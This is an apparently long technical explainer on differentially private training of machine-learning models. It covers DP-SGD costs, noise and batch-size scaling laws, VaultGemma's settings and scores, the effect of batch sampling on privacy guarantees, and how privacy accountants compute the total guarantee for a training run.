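The learning rate needs less careful tuning. On MNIST, Abadi and colleagues found that accuracy was stable for rates from 0.01 to 0.07, peaked at 0.05 and dropped sharply at much higher rates. Developers usually shrink the rate toward zero late in training so that the model can converge. The noise keeps a private model from converging that precisely, so very small rates bring no benefit. McKenna and colleagues found that all their models had the same best rate without noise, and that the best rate fell only gradually as noise increased.

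### The cost of a gradient for every example

Training software normally computes one combined gradient for the whole batch without forming the individual ones, which is much of why it is fast. DP-SGD needs the length of each example's gradient before adding it to the sum. For a model with a billion parameters, one gradient takes 4 gigabytes at 32 bits per number, so half a million of them would take about 2 petabytes. The program therefore has to process a few examples at a time, clip each gradient and add it to a running total. *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning* puts the slowdown at 10 to 30 times per training epoch.

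Several methods make clipping more efficient. Ghost clipping computes the length of each example's gradient without forming the gradient itself. In a simple layer, one example's gradient is the product of two vectors, the layer's input and an error signal, so its length is the product of their lengths. The program then multiplies each example's loss by the right clipping factor and computes a single combined gradient, which equals the sum of the clipped gradients. This takes two passes through the network instead of the usual one, though a later version needs only one. Code that processes many examples in parallel also helps, and in some cases ran 50 times faster than the best alternative.

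McKenna and colleagues argue that, with efficient code on large clusters, clipping and adding noise take little work compared with computing the gradients. If so, private training of a large model takes a lot of computation mainly because it needs very large batches.

### Noise, batch size and scaling laws

The program divides both the gradients and the noise by the expected batch size B, so the noise in the average gradient has standard deviation σC/B in each coordinate. McKenna and colleagues set C = 1 and call σ/B the noise-batch ratio. Privacy depends on σ, but the ratio largely determines how well the model learns. The noise is usually larger than the random variation between batches, so the ratio predicts the quality of the gradients fairly well.

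Larger batches lower the ratio up to a point. Abadi and colleagues proved that, when batches are large enough, it suffices to choose

σ = c · q · √(T · ln(1/δ)) / ε

for some constant c. Since q = B/N, dividing both sides by B gives

σ/B = c · √(T · ln(1/δ)) / (ε · N)

The formula does not contain the batch size B, so in this range only more data, a larger ε or fewer steps can reduce the noise. It does not apply to small batches, because σ has to stay large enough to hide an example in the few steps that include it. With small batches, σ changes slowly with B, so doubling the batch nearly halves σ/B. Ponomareva and colleagues found that the benefit of larger batches fades when B is roughly N · √(ε/T).

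Abadi and colleagues recommended a batch size of about √N, which is 245 for the 60,000 images of MNIST. Later researchers favour much larger batches. The reproduction experiments in *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning* consistently gave better results with large batches and a high σ.

McKenna and colleagues turned these relationships into scaling laws, which predict a model's loss from its size and training budget. They trained versions of BERT, a language model that learns to fill in hidden words, with 4.5 million to 778 million parameters, at 18 noise levels and for up to 128,000 steps. All runs used batches of 1,024. To predict the loss at other batch sizes, they calculated the noise-batch ratio that a given batch size, dataset and ε would produce, and looked up the loss at that ratio. The table shows the best settings they found at ε = 4 and δ =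 10⁻⁸, with enough computation that adding more would not usefully improve the model. Each person contributes one sequence of up to 512 tokens.

| People in the dataset | Parameters | Batch size | Steps | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 4.6 million | 4,100 | 1,800 | 6.65 |
| 1 million | 19 million | 23,000 | 6,500 | 4.62 |
| 10 million | 49 million | 220,000 | 11,000 | 2.81 |
| 100 million | 330 million | 880,000 | 49,000 | 1.66 |
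| 1 billion | 330 million | 880,000 | 110,000 | 1.23 |

A model with a loss of 1.23 typically gives the correct token a probability of about 29%, while one with a loss of 6.65 gives it about 0.1%. A model of this kind therefore learns almost nothing when it is trained privately from scratch on data from 100,000 people.

More data can replace a larger ε. Training on ten times as many people at ε = 4 gives nearly the same loss as training on the smaller group at ε = 64. This holds for 1 million people against 100,000, 10 million against 1 million, and 100 million against 10 million. For a company with many users, collecting more data is better than raising ε, because ε = 64 gives almost no protection against membership inference.

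Private models should also be much smaller than ordinary ones for the same amount of computation. With 10²² arithmetic operations, the best private model has about 100 million parameters and the best ordinary one about 10 billion. The usual rule for ordinary training is 20 tokens per parameter, but McKenna and colleagues found that private training works best with 1,000 to 100,000 when ε is between 1 and 10. Even at ε = 1,000, the best settings were closer to those for ε = 1 than to those for ordinary training. A developer who adds DP-SGD to a standard recipe will therefore get a poor model. In one comparison, a 335-million-parameter model trained with DP-SGD but otherwise ordinary settings, including batches of 1,295, performed very badly at most values of ε. Models with better settings matched the best of three such fixed recipes with a fifth of the computation.

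Contrary to the theory, smaller batches gave a lower loss than larger ones with the same noise-batch ratio at medium and high noise levels. In one test, the loss was 3.59 with batches of 128 and 4.06 with batches of 8,192. McKenna and colleagues ruled out the learning rate and several other causes but could not explain the effect. Batches of 2,048 and 8,192 behaved almost alike, so the laws are probably more reliable for the large batches that private training needs.

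### VaultGemma's settings and scores

Google used the scaling laws to plan VaultGemma. For each model size and noise level, its researchers trained seven models with different learning rates and fitted a curve to find the best rate, instead of choosing from a short list. *VaultGemma* reports that the final loss was within 1% of the prediction.

The run took 100,000 steps with an expected batch of 517,989 sequences and σ = 0.614. The noise-batch ratio was 0.614 / 517,989, or about 1.2 × 10⁻⁶, so each coordinate of the average gradient carried noise of about a millionth of the clipping norm C. Across a billion coordinates, the noise vector has a length of about 0.04 C (1.2 × 10⁻⁶ times the square root of a billion). The average clipped gradient can reach length C only if all the examples' gradients point in the same direction. In practice their directions mostly differ, so the average is much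 shorter than C and the noise is much more than 4% of its length.

By a rough calculation, a batch a hundredth of the size would have let σ fall only to about 0.42 at the same ε and δ, making the ratio of σ to batch size about 70 times higher. Larger batches would have helped further, because with nearly 13 billion sequences, N · √(ε/T) is about 57 million, 110 times the batch that Google used. Computing power therefore limited the model more than the amount of data did.

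The batch size was determined by the hardware. Google used 2,048 chips, each of which processed four sequences at a time, and combined 64 rounds into one step. Each step therefore had room for 524,288 sequences, 1.2% more than the expected batch. The actual number varied randomly by about 720 from step to step, so it almost never exceeded the available room. The program added an independent share of the noise in each round, and the shares added up to the full amount.

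In total, the program processed about 52 billion sequences, or 53 trillion tokens, so it used each sequence about four times on average. Google cut the sequence length to 1,024 tokens so that it could use larger batches. By the standard estimate of six operations per parameter per token, the run took about 3 × 10²³ operations. VaultGemma has one billion parameters, but under the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, the same computation would train an ordinary model of about 50 billion parameters on a trillion tokens.

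The table compares it with Gemma 3 1B, an ordinary Google model of the same size, and with the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. The scores are percentages of correct answers.

| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (choosing how an everyday scene continues) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| ARC-E (school science questions) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
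| SIQA (reasoning about social situations) | 46.2 | 49.3 | not reported |
| TriviaQA (trivia, after five sample questions) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

In its announcement of *VaultGemma*, Google describes the model as comparable to non-private models from about five years earlier. This comparison is fair for science questions but generous for HellaSwag, where GPT-2 beats VaultGemma by nearly nine points and random guessing scores 25%. VaultGemma answers almost twice as many trivia questions as GPT-2, but fewer than a third as many as Gemma 3. The privacy guarantee keeps the model from learning facts that appear in only a few sequences, so one would expect it to lower trivia scores the most. Some of the gap to Gemma 3 has other causes, since VaultGemma follows Gemma 2's older training recipe.

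Scaling up private training would take more data as well as more computing power. McKenna and colleagues estimate that the best private training of a billion-parameter model could use data from a billion people, an ε of about 10 and 10²³ operations. By contrast, scaling laws for non-private training suggest a 20-billion-parameter model for about two billion examples.

### Private fine-tuning

Fine-tuning a public model privately loses much less accuracy than training one privately from scratch. *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning* reports CIFAR-10 results, from 500 runs of each setting, for a network trained from scratch and one pretrained on ImageNet.

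| ε | Trained from scratch | Pretrained, then fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42.5% | 97.8% |
| 4 | 60.2% | 98.0% |
| 8 | 66.6% | 98.0% |
| No privacy | 77.6% | 98.3% |

Fine-tuning with ε = 1 lowers accuracy on CIFAR-10 by half a percentage point, but this is a favourable case because CIFAR-10 resembles the public images used for pretraining. The choice of ε matters more on harder tasks. A model pretrained on web images and fine-tuned on a few thousand photographs to recognise cat and dog breeds reached 72.2% accuracy at ε = 1 and 88.2% at ε = 8. On a larger set of scenes, such as kitchens and beaches, accuracy was 72.7% and 79.5%. Mixing the private photographs with images from a public image generator raised accuracy on the pet task at ε = 1 to 83.2%, with no extra privacy loss.

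Developers often fine-tune only some of the parameters to reduce the noise. The length of the noise grows with the square root of the number of parameters updated, while a clipped gradient has length at most C, so updating a million parameters instead of a billion makes the noise about 32 times shorter. One method updates only the bias terms, the constants that a network adds in each layer, which make up about 0.1% of the parameters. But updating too few parameters may make the network fit the new task poorly, and it is hard to know in advance which ones to update. One paper reported that fine-tuning the first and last layers works best. In a reproduction on a different type of network and more datasets, this was no better than updating the last layer alone, and in some cases worse than updating all the parameters.

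### How well claimed advances hold up

Papers on DP-SGD techniques often claim record accuracy. Reproduction experiments on eleven of these techniques, all for images, matched every paper's results in its original setting, but only seven techniques kept their full advantage with other datasets or network designs.

The largest gain came from self-augmentation, which averages the gradients of several altered copies of an image, such as flipped or shifted versions, before clipping. Each image still contributes one clipped gradient, so the guarantee does not change. For models trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, self-augmentation raised accuracy from 71.7% to 77.8% at ε = 8, but only from 32.2% to 32.4% at ε = 0.1. Another technique, which replaces part of the learning with hand-designed image features, was more accurate than self-augmentation at ε = 1 (60.9% versus 56.8%) but less accurate at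 ε = 8 (72.4% versus 78.7%), so the better choice depends on the target ε.

Some changes that improved accuracy on their own did not help when combined. An extra normalization layer, which rescales the values inside the network, raised the basic design's accuracy by one percentage point. When the researchers added it after reordering the other layers, accuracy fell from 74.1% to 73.0%. In another test, on a pretrained network, the ordinary clipping method reached 97.3% accuracy, compared with 95.1% for a newer one. The ordinary method's result happened to set a new record for CIFAR-10 at ε = 1.

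Small accuracy gains are hard to verify because results vary by chance. Across 500 training runs from scratch at ε = 4, differing only in their random numbers, accuracy ranged from 57.9% to 63.5%. To test how easily selective reporting could mislead, the researchers compared the best three of ten runs with three random runs of the same method, and repeated this 1,000 times. A common rule of thumb is to accept an improvement if the averages differ by more than the spread of the runs. At ε = 0.5, this rule produced a false improvement 402 times, and a paired t-test produced one 191 times.

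Trying several random seeds and keeping the best model is reasonable in ordinary training but is a privacy error in DP-SGD. Anyone who can reproduce that choice can narrow down the noise, much as if the developer had published the seed.

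## How random batches strengthen the guarantee

One DP-SGD step with σ = 1 satisfies ε ≈ 4.4 at δ = 10⁻⁵ for an example that is certain to be in the batch. Training takes thousands of steps, so the guarantee would become meaningless long before the model was useful. Developers avoid this by drawing each batch at random and keeping the draw secret. A given example then has only a small chance of affecting any one step, and an attacker who sees the step's output cannot be sure whether it did. This reduces ε, an effect called amplification by subsampling. The size of the reduction depends on how the program draws the batches, and many developers calculate ε for one way of drawing them but train with another.

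### The amplification theorem

Suppose a step is (ε, δ)-differentially private for the examples in its batch, and each example enters the batch with probability q. For the dataset as a whole, the step then satisfies

ε′ = ln(1 + q(e^ε − 1)) and δ′ = qδ

The proof is shortest for Poisson subsampling, in which each example enters each batch independently with probability q. Let D contain the target's example and let D′ lack it, and take any set S of outputs. Write a for the probability that the output falls in S when the target's example stays out of the batch, and b for the probability when it enters. Then

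Pr[M(D) ∈ S] = (1 − q)·a + q·b

The other examples enter the batch without regard to the target's. If the target's example stays out, the batch therefore has the same distribution as under D′, and a equals Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]. If it enters, the batch is one that D′ could have produced plus one example, so the definition of differential privacy gives b ≤ e^ε · a + δ. Substituting this gives

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ (1 − q + q·e^ε) · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + qδ

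The bracket is e^(ε′). A similar calculation covers the opposite direction.

For ε = 1 and q = 0.001, ε′ is ln(1 + 0.001 × 1.718), or about 0.0017. When ε is small, ε′ is close to qε, but the benefit shrinks as ε grows. At the same q, ε′ is about 0.077 for the step with ε ≈ 4.4 and about 1.4 for a step with ε = 8. Sampling makes the example unlikely to be in the batch, but even a small chance matters if the output would reveal the example whenever it is there.

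No smaller bound holds in general. Suppose a step uses randomized response to report whether anyone in the batch has a certain disease, and only the target has it. Adding the target's record to the dataset then multiplies the probability of "yes" by exactly 1 + q(e^ε − 1).

Random batches can lower the total ε for an epoch. If an epoch has 1,000 steps with q = 0.001, and each step has ε = 1 and δ = 0 for the examples in its batch, the advanced composition rule gives a total of ε ≈ 0.29 at δ = 10⁻⁶. Dividing the data into 1,000 fixed batches would also use each example once, but the total would be ε = 1.

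Applying the two theorems one after the other gives a needlessly large total for DP-SGD, because each includes a separate allowance for the rare, very revealing outputs of Gaussian noise when one would be enough. Accountants, the programs that calculate the total for a training run, avoid this by tracking the distribution of the privacy loss through all the steps.

### Conditions on the draw

The theorem assumes that the attacker does not know which examples were in each batch. If an attacker learns that steps 12, 480 and 733 used the target's example, the privacy loss at each of those steps is bounded only by the full ε, not the smaller value that random sampling gives. The stronger guarantee therefore depends on protecting the sampler's random seed, and any log of which examples went into which batch, as carefully as the seed for the noise.

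A small chance of inclusion is not enough if the examples enter together. Suppose a program uses the whole dataset with probability 0.001 and otherwise uses none of it, so each person's chance of inclusion is 0.001. If the dataset is large, the output will usually show whether the program used it. When it did, an attacker knows that the target's record was included if it is in the dataset. The proof fails because a no longer equals the probability under D′.

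The guarantee also depends on the neighbouring relation. Poisson subsampling suits add-or-remove, because removing one example from the dataset doesn't change the others' chances of being drawn. If the program instead draws exactly m examples at random for each batch, another example takes the target's place when the target is left out. This replacement can change the sum of clipped gradients by 2C, where C is the clipping norm. With σ = 1, a replacement in the batch gives ε ≈ 10 at δ = 10⁻⁵, which the theorem reduces to about 3.1 at q = 0.001. Poisson subsampling with the same noise gives ε of at most 0.16 under replace-one, by the group rule, at a similar δ.

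### Shuffled batches and the Poisson figure

Most training software does neither. It shuffles the dataset at the start of each epoch and cuts it into equal batches, because large datasets are slow to read in random order and hardware works best with batches of one size. Abadi and colleagues did this in 2016, but assumed Poisson subsampling in their analysis because it was easier to analyze. Many developers have since trained on shuffled batches and reported the ε calculated for Poisson subsampling.

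Chua, Ghazi and colleagues (2025) showed how wrong this can be in *Bridging the Privacy Accounting Gap in DP-SGD*. Their main example is one epoch of 10,000 steps with σ = 0.4, under the zero-out relation. The table gives δ at ε = 4 for four ways of forming batches. Random allocation means putting each example into one randomly chosen batch.

| Method | Batch size | Uses of an example per epoch | δ at ε = 4 |
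|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed order | Fixed | Exactly one | 0.244 |
| Shuffling | Fixed | Exactly one | At least 0.226 |
| Poisson subsampling | Varies | One on average | At most 0.0000118 |
| Random allocation | Varies | Exactly one | About 0.00001 |

The last figure comes from a formula for a lower limit that Chua and colleagues found to be close to the true value in their tests. In this example, shuffling is barely better than never changing the order of the data. With shuffling, δ is still at least 7.5 × 10⁻⁵ at ε = 12. A developer who shuffled and reported ε = 4 at δ = 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ would understate the true ε by more than a factor of three.

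In the attack behind the shuffling figure, each example contributes a single number, which is 1 for the target and −1 for every other example. A batch of b examples sums to −b without the target and −b + 2 with it. If a blank replaces the target's example, its batch sums to −b + 1. The attacker adds b to each of the 10,000 noisy sums and answers "member" if the largest result exceeds 2.18. This finds 32.7% of members and wrongly flags 0.18% of non-members. If the Poisson guarantee applied, no attack with so few false positives could find more than about 10% of members.

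The attack works because the other examples reveal which batch contains the target. All batches have the same size, so the target's batch contains one fewer −1 than the rest, and its sum differs from the others even when the target is blank. Poisson subsampling and random allocation assign the other examples to batches independently of the target, so their positions carry no information about it.

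Random allocation needs only a small change to a shuffling program. The program still shuffles the dataset, but it draws the batch sizes at random, which has the same effect as assigning each example to a batch independently at random. Chua and colleagues proved that random allocation is always at least as private as shuffling. They also trained models for one epoch on two advertising datasets, of 46 million and 16 million examples, using shuffling, Poisson subsampling and random allocation with the same noise level σ. For σ between 0.1 and 0.4, the three methods gave models of similar quality.

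### Overfull batches and visible batch sizes

Poisson subsampling and random allocation both produce batches of varying size, which is awkward for hardware designed for a fixed size. The usual solution for Poisson subsampling is to set a maximum size, fill smaller batches with blank examples, and randomly drop the excess from larger ones. Chua and colleagues give a way to do this for datasets too large for memory. Their method draws a separate random list of batch numbers for each example, then gathers the examples for each batch in a second pass over the data.

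Truncating a batch that exceeds its maximum size weakens the guarantee, because whether one example is kept then depends on the others. Chua and colleagues account for this by increasing δ based on the probability of overflow. If a single batch overflows with probability p, then T steps add at most T · (1 + e^ε) · p to δ. VaultGemma's batches had room for almost nine standard deviations more than the average number of sequences. Over 100,000 steps at ε = 2, this adds at most about 10⁻¹² to δ, or 1% of the reported value.

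Smaller batches need proportionally more spare places. When batches average 1,024 examples, their size has a standard deviation of 32, so the same margin would leave over a fifth of the places empty. *Counting on Dummies* (Feldman, McMillan and Talwar, 2026) describes a 2025 analysis by Ganesh that allows a smaller margin by calculating how an overflow affects sensitivity. Suppose the limit is 1,000 examples and 1,000 others have already been drawn. If the target's example is also drawn, the program must drop one, and if it drops somebody else's, the target's gradient replaces theirs. The sum can then change by 2C instead of C, which doubles the sensitivity. Ganesh's analysis counts the doubled sensitivity only in proportion to the chance of an overflow, but the average batch must still stay well below the limit.

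A second problem arises when someone can see the batch sizes. In federated learning, the server that adds up the phones' messages can usually count them. Suppose an attacker knows that 1,000 phones other than the target's joined a round. If the attacker learns that the server received 1,001 messages, they know the target joined, and sampling gives the target no protection in that round.

Feldman and colleagues solve both problems by adding a random number of dummy examples, with gradients of zero, to every batch. Suppose the server now counts 1,040 entries. Either the target joined and there are 39 dummies, or the target did not join and there are 40. The count reveals little about whether the target joined if 39 and 40 dummies are about equally likely. The two possible batches differ in only one entry, which is either the target's gradient or a zero. If the program then keeps a random 1,024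 entries, the batches either become identical or still differ in that one entry, so their sums still differ by at most C.

Feldman and colleagues prove a guarantee for the count and the noisy sum together, then apply the amplification theorem to both. The count also benefits from the sampling, so it needs fewer dummies. Adding noise to the counts separately and then composing the two guarantees would not be valid, because the two releases are not independent: the draw that determines the counts is the same draw whose secrecy protects the gradients.

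In their experiments, the dummies raised the privacy loss by less than 1% once their average number reached the standard deviation of the batch size. That is 32 dummies for an average batch of 1,024, or about 3% more entries. For the same share of real examples in a cut batch, the method also had a much lower privacy loss than Ganesh's analysis gives without dummies. It works for random allocation too, for which no other analysis of cut batches exists.

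Phones can create the dummy messages by flipping private coins, if an anonymizing layer keeps the server from telling them apart from real messages. The proof then covers a person whose data are missing but whose phone still sends dummies. A phone that leaves the system changes the number of dummies in every round, and Feldman and colleagues have not yet analysed that case.

### Using each example equally often

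Poisson subsampling uses some examples far more than others. In a run of 176 steps that uses each example three times on average, about 5% of the examples never enter a batch and about 1% enter eight or more. Chua and colleagues proved that, for large enough ε, Poisson subsampling is less private than processing the data in a fixed order, which uses every example once per epoch.

*Less Random, More Private* (Dong and Özgür, 2026) explains why the chance of an example being used many times weakens the guarantee for everyone. When the noise is small, the largest term in the privacy loss is n/(2σ²), where n is the number of steps that used the example. This term is nearly three times as large at eight uses as at three, and δ depends on the rare cases in which the loss is large.

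Random allocation removes this variation by using every example in exactly k of the T steps, chosen at random. Dong and Özgür proved that, in the limits of very low and very high noise, it is the best of all schemes that choose each example's steps independently of the other examples and use each example k times on average.

At low noise, random allocation gives a stronger guarantee than Poisson subsampling, even though Poisson subsampling is more random. With Poisson subsampling, an attacker has to consider more patterns of use, including those with far more or fewer than k uses. But the extra patterns change the privacy loss only by a constant, whereas variation in the number of uses changes it by an amount proportional to 1/σ². Among schemes with exactly k uses, more randomness helps. For example, requiring one use in each block of T/k consecutive steps allows fewer patterns than random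 allocation and gives a weaker guarantee. At high noise, the loss depends mainly on the chance of use at each step, which is the same for Poisson subsampling and random allocation, so the two become almost equal.

To test this, Dong and Özgür calculated the smallest σ that meets the target for each of more than 60 combinations of ε, δ, steps and uses from published training studies. The table shows five of them, all with δ near 10⁻⁵.

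| ε | Steps | Uses per example | σ with Poisson | σ with random allocation | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 176 | 3 | 0.560 | 0.506 | −9.6% |
| 3 | 391 | 5 | 0.772 | 0.740 | −4.1% |
| 8 | 1,172 | 30 | 0.840 | 0.806 | −4.0% |
| 3 | 1,953 | 50 | 1.74 | 1.71 | −1.7% |
| 1 | 906 | 297 | 36.9 | 37.0 | +0.3% |

The 9.6% saving is the largest Dong and Özgür found, and it comes from a run with a high ε and few uses per example. The slight increase in the last row arises because they estimated the guarantee by simulating many runs and had to set aside part of δ for the chance that the simulation was wrong. Each estimate took 12 minutes to 12 hours on 16 to 32 processor cores. Earlier, looser methods had made random allocation look worse than Poisson subsampling in many of these cases.

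They did not train any models, and relied on earlier findings that model quality depends on the noise and the average number of uses, not on the pattern of use. The gain for a large run is probably modest. With Poisson subsampling, two cases in their table need almost the same noise as VaultGemma, whose σ was 0.614. Random allocation needs 8% less noise in one of them, with five uses in 195 steps at ε = 8, but only 2% less in the other, with ten uses in 6,250 steps at ε = 3. VaultGemma, which took 100,000 steps at ε = 2, is more like the second case.

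### A floor under the noise

Sampling cannot make up for very low noise, however many steps an epoch has. Ertan and van Dijk (2026), in *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy–Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD*, proved a limit for one shuffled epoch of M steps. At least one of the following must hold:

σ ≥ 1/√(2 ln M) or κ ≥ (1/√8) · (1 − 1/√(4π ln M))

Here κ is the separation, which measures how far the best attack is from guessing. Guessing gives equal true and false positive rates, and the largest difference any attack can achieve between them is √2 · κ. The separation ranges from 0, for perfect privacy, to 1/√2.

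For M = 10,000, ln M is 9.21, so the threshold for σ is 1/√18.42, or about 0.23. If σ is smaller, κ is at least 0.32, and some attack has a true positive rate at least 45 percentage points above its false positive rate.

The proof uses such an attack. After rescaling, the attacker has one number for each of the M steps. Without the target's example, all of them are normal noise with standard deviation 1. With it, one randomly chosen number is higher by 1/σ. The attacker answers "member" if the largest number exceeds 1/σ. The raised number exceeds 1/σ half the time. The largest of M noise values is usually below √(2 ln M), so if 1/σ is at least that high, noise alone rarely triggers the test. At the floor for M = 10,000, the attack finds 54% of members with 8.5% false positives.

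The floor falls very slowly as the number of steps in an epoch grows. It is about 0.24 for 5,000 steps and 0.17 for 23 million, and reaching 0.1 would take about 5 × 10²¹ steps. The same floor applies to random allocation. With Poisson subsampling, the floor for σ is the same, but the limit on κ is multiplied by 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63, because an example has a 37% chance of never entering a batch during the epoch.

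Ertan and van Dijk conclude that DP-SGD cannot combine strong privacy against a worst-case attacker with high accuracy. To show how the floor on σ affects accuracy, they trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 with σ set exactly to that floor. The table gives the accuracy after 25 shuffled epochs.

| Batch size | σ at the floor | Accuracy without noise | Accuracy with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.29 | 82.2% | 43.4% |
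| 512 | 0.33 | 79.5% | 61.9% |
| 4,096 | 0.45 | 54.5% | 48.3% |

These results do not support such a broad conclusion. The accuracy loss shrinks from 39 points to 6 as the batches grow, even though σ rises, because the program divides the noise by the batch size. The best noisy model is still far less accurate than the best noiseless one, but Ertan and van Dijk chose most of the training settings for runs without noise, and McKenna and colleagues found that such settings work badly for private training.

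Published private training already uses more noise than the floor requires. The σ values that Dong and Özgür calculated for published set-ups range from about 0.5 to 37. The lowest, 0.506, is for a run with about 59 steps per epoch, for which the floor is 0.35. VaultGemma used 0.614 with about 25,000 steps per epoch, for which the floor is 0.22. These runs need the extra noise because noise at the floor is far too little for a small ε. At the floor, the CIFAR-10 run with batches of 128 has an ε of at least 19.5 after one epoch and 219 after 25. The floor therefore makes no practical difference to a developer who wants a single-digit ε. Ertan and van Dijk write that their result does not make private learning infeasible, and they attribute the limit to the worst-case attacker that the definition assumes.

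In *Trade-off Functions for DP-SGD with Subsampling based on Random Allocation*, Van Dijk and Ertan (2026) later proved a more encouraging result, that one epoch of random allocation can come close to perfect privacy when σ is higher and M is large. Their conditions imply that σ is at least √(3/ln M), which is 0.57 for 10,000 steps. With σ = 1 and an epoch of about 1.14 million steps and 11.4 million examples, their bound guarantees that no attack's true positive rate exceeds its false positive rate by more than one percentage point.

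That set-up has only about ten examples per batch, too few for useful training at σ = 1, but the bound is very conservative. A simpler formula, which closely matched their numerical checks, gives a difference of about half a percentage point for σ = 1 and only 10,000 steps. At σ = 0.23, the difference was at least 45 points.

A difference of one percentage point is not a sufficient guarantee, because it amounts to ε = 0 with δ = 0.01. That δ is far above 1/n for a dataset of 11.4 million examples, so a developer would still have to calculate ε at a much smaller δ.

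## Calculating and reporting the total for a training run

Private training can involve 100,000 noisy steps, and the developer needs one guarantee for all of them. A privacy accountant calculates it from σ, the sampling rate, the number of steps and δ. Different accountants can produce very different results for the same run, because some keep only one or two numbers for each step and others keep the whole distribution of the privacy loss.

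Suppose a hospital publishes 1,000 counts and adds Gaussian noise with σ = 50 to each. One patient may appear in all of them, and the total δ should be 10⁻⁶. There is no sampling. The table shows the ε that each method gives.

| What the accountant tracks | Total | ε at δ = 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| ε and δ of each count, basic composition | 1,000 × 0.132 | 132 |
| ε and δ of each count, advanced composition | 22.4 + 18.5 | 41 |
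| Rényi divergence or ρ, simple conversion | ρ = 0.2 | 3.52 |
| Rényi divergence or ρ, sharper conversion | ρ = 0.2 | 3.13 |
| μ, exact conversion | μ = 0.632 | 2.92 |

All five are valid upper limits for the same noise, so the hospital can report the smallest.

### Why ε and δ add up badly

For the first two rows, each count gets a δ of 5 × 10⁻¹⁰. That uses half of the total, and the advanced rule needs the other half. The classical formula for Gaussian noise then gives each count ε = √(2 ln(1.25/δ))/σ = 6.58/50 = 0.132. Basic composition multiplies this by 1,000. Advanced composition gives

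√(2 × 1,000 × ln(2 × 10⁶)) × 0.132 + 1,000 × 0.132 × (e^0.132 − 1) = 22.4 + 18.5 = 40.9

The looseness of the classical formula is not the main reason the totals are too high. The exact formula lowers the ε of each count to 0.103 and the totals to 103 and 29, but even 29 is ten times too high. The privacy loss of one count is typically about 0.02 in either direction. With a δ of only 5 × 10⁻¹⁰, ε must be more than five standard deviations above the mean loss, and the composition rules must then allow for a mechanism whose loss is that large every time.

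### Moments and Rényi divergence

Abadi and colleagues avoided this problem in 2016 with the moments accountant. It tracks the average of e^(tZ), the same quantity as in the proof of advanced composition, where Z is the privacy loss and t is any positive number. Its logarithm adds up over releases. Mironov restated the idea in 2017 as Rényi differential privacy, which by now includes the moments accountant as a special case, according to Bok (2026), in *Can Rényi Accountants Beat Lossless Accountants for DP-SGD?*

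The Rényi divergence of order α, for α above 1, is

D_α = ln(average of e^((α−1)Z)) / (α − 1)

At orders near 1 it is close to the average privacy loss, and at high orders the rare large losses dominate it. For a count with Gaussian noise it equals α/(2σ²), or 0.0002α here. Divergences of the same order add up, so the total for 1,000 counts is 0.2α. To convert it, the accountant uses

ε = D_α + ln(1/δ)/(α − 1)

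This holds at every order, so the accountant tries many orders and keeps the smallest result. Order 2 gives 0.4 + 13.8 = 14.2, order 9 gives 1.8 + 1.7 = 3.5, and order 50 gives 10 + 0.3 = 10.3.

The conversion loses the accuracy. Steinke shows that the true δ is the average of max(0, 1 − e^(ε−Z)), but a Rényi accountant tracks only averages of exponentials of Z, so it replaces this function with an exponential curve that is never below it. The simple conversion uses a curve that equals 1 at Z = ε, where the true function is still 0. Steinke's sharper conversion lowers the curve until it touches the function, which reduces ε from 3.52 to 3.13.

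### Concentrated differential privacy

The Rényi divergence of Gaussian noise is proportional to the order, so one number describes it at all orders. A mechanism satisfies ρ-concentrated differential privacy if its divergence is at most ρα at every order α. Each count has ρ = 1/(2σ²) = 0.0002, and the ρ values add up to 0.2. The simple conversion is

ε = ρ + 2√(ρ ln(1/δ)) = 0.2 + 2√(0.2 × 13.8) = 3.52

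This is the Rényi result at the best order, without the search.

A single ρ works badly for steps that use random batches because it has to cover every order. At very high orders, the divergence depends mostly on rare outputs that expose an example. Sampling makes these outputs less frequent but no less revealing, so the divergence at those orders is nearly as large as it would be without sampling, and ρ reflects almost none of the benefit of sampling.

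### Gaussian differential privacy

Dong, Roth and Su proposed measuring privacy by how hard it is for an attacker to tell from a mechanism's output which of two neighbouring datasets it was run on. A mechanism satisfies μ-Gaussian differential privacy if this is at least as hard as telling from a single draw which of two normal distributions it came from, when both have variance 1 and their means are μ apart. An attack with false positive rate a then has a true positive rate of at most Φ(μ − z), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function and z is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability a.

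One count has μ = 1/σ = 0.02. The squares of the μ values add up, so the total is √(1,000 × 0.02²) = 0.632. The privacy loss then follows a normal distribution with mean μ²/2 = 0.2 and standard deviation 0.632, and the exact δ is

δ = Pr[G > (ε − 0.2)/0.632] − e^ε · Pr[G > (ε + 0.2)/0.632]

where G is a standard normal number. At ε = 2.92 this is 8.5 × 10⁻⁶ − 7.5 × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻⁶. The first term is the probability that the loss exceeds ε. The second subtracts most of it, because a loss only slightly above ε barely breaks the limit.

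This calculation is exact as long as the noise is Gaussian and every release uses all the data. Otherwise, the developer has to find a μ whose guarantee holds for the actual mechanism, and that bound may be loose.

### The full privacy loss distribution

The most general accountants keep the whole distribution of the privacy loss. Because the losses of separate releases add up, the distribution of the total is the convolution of the separate distributions. The fast Fourier transform (FFT) makes this quick, because it turns convolution into multiplication. To compose 1,000 identical steps, the accountant transforms the distribution of one step, raises each entry to the 1,000th power and transforms the result back. It can then calculate δ for any ε. Several libraries for private training use this method. *Fast Privacy Loss Accounting for Random Allocation via Multiscale FFT* (Feldman and Shenfeld,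 2026) calls it the standard one for DP-SGD.

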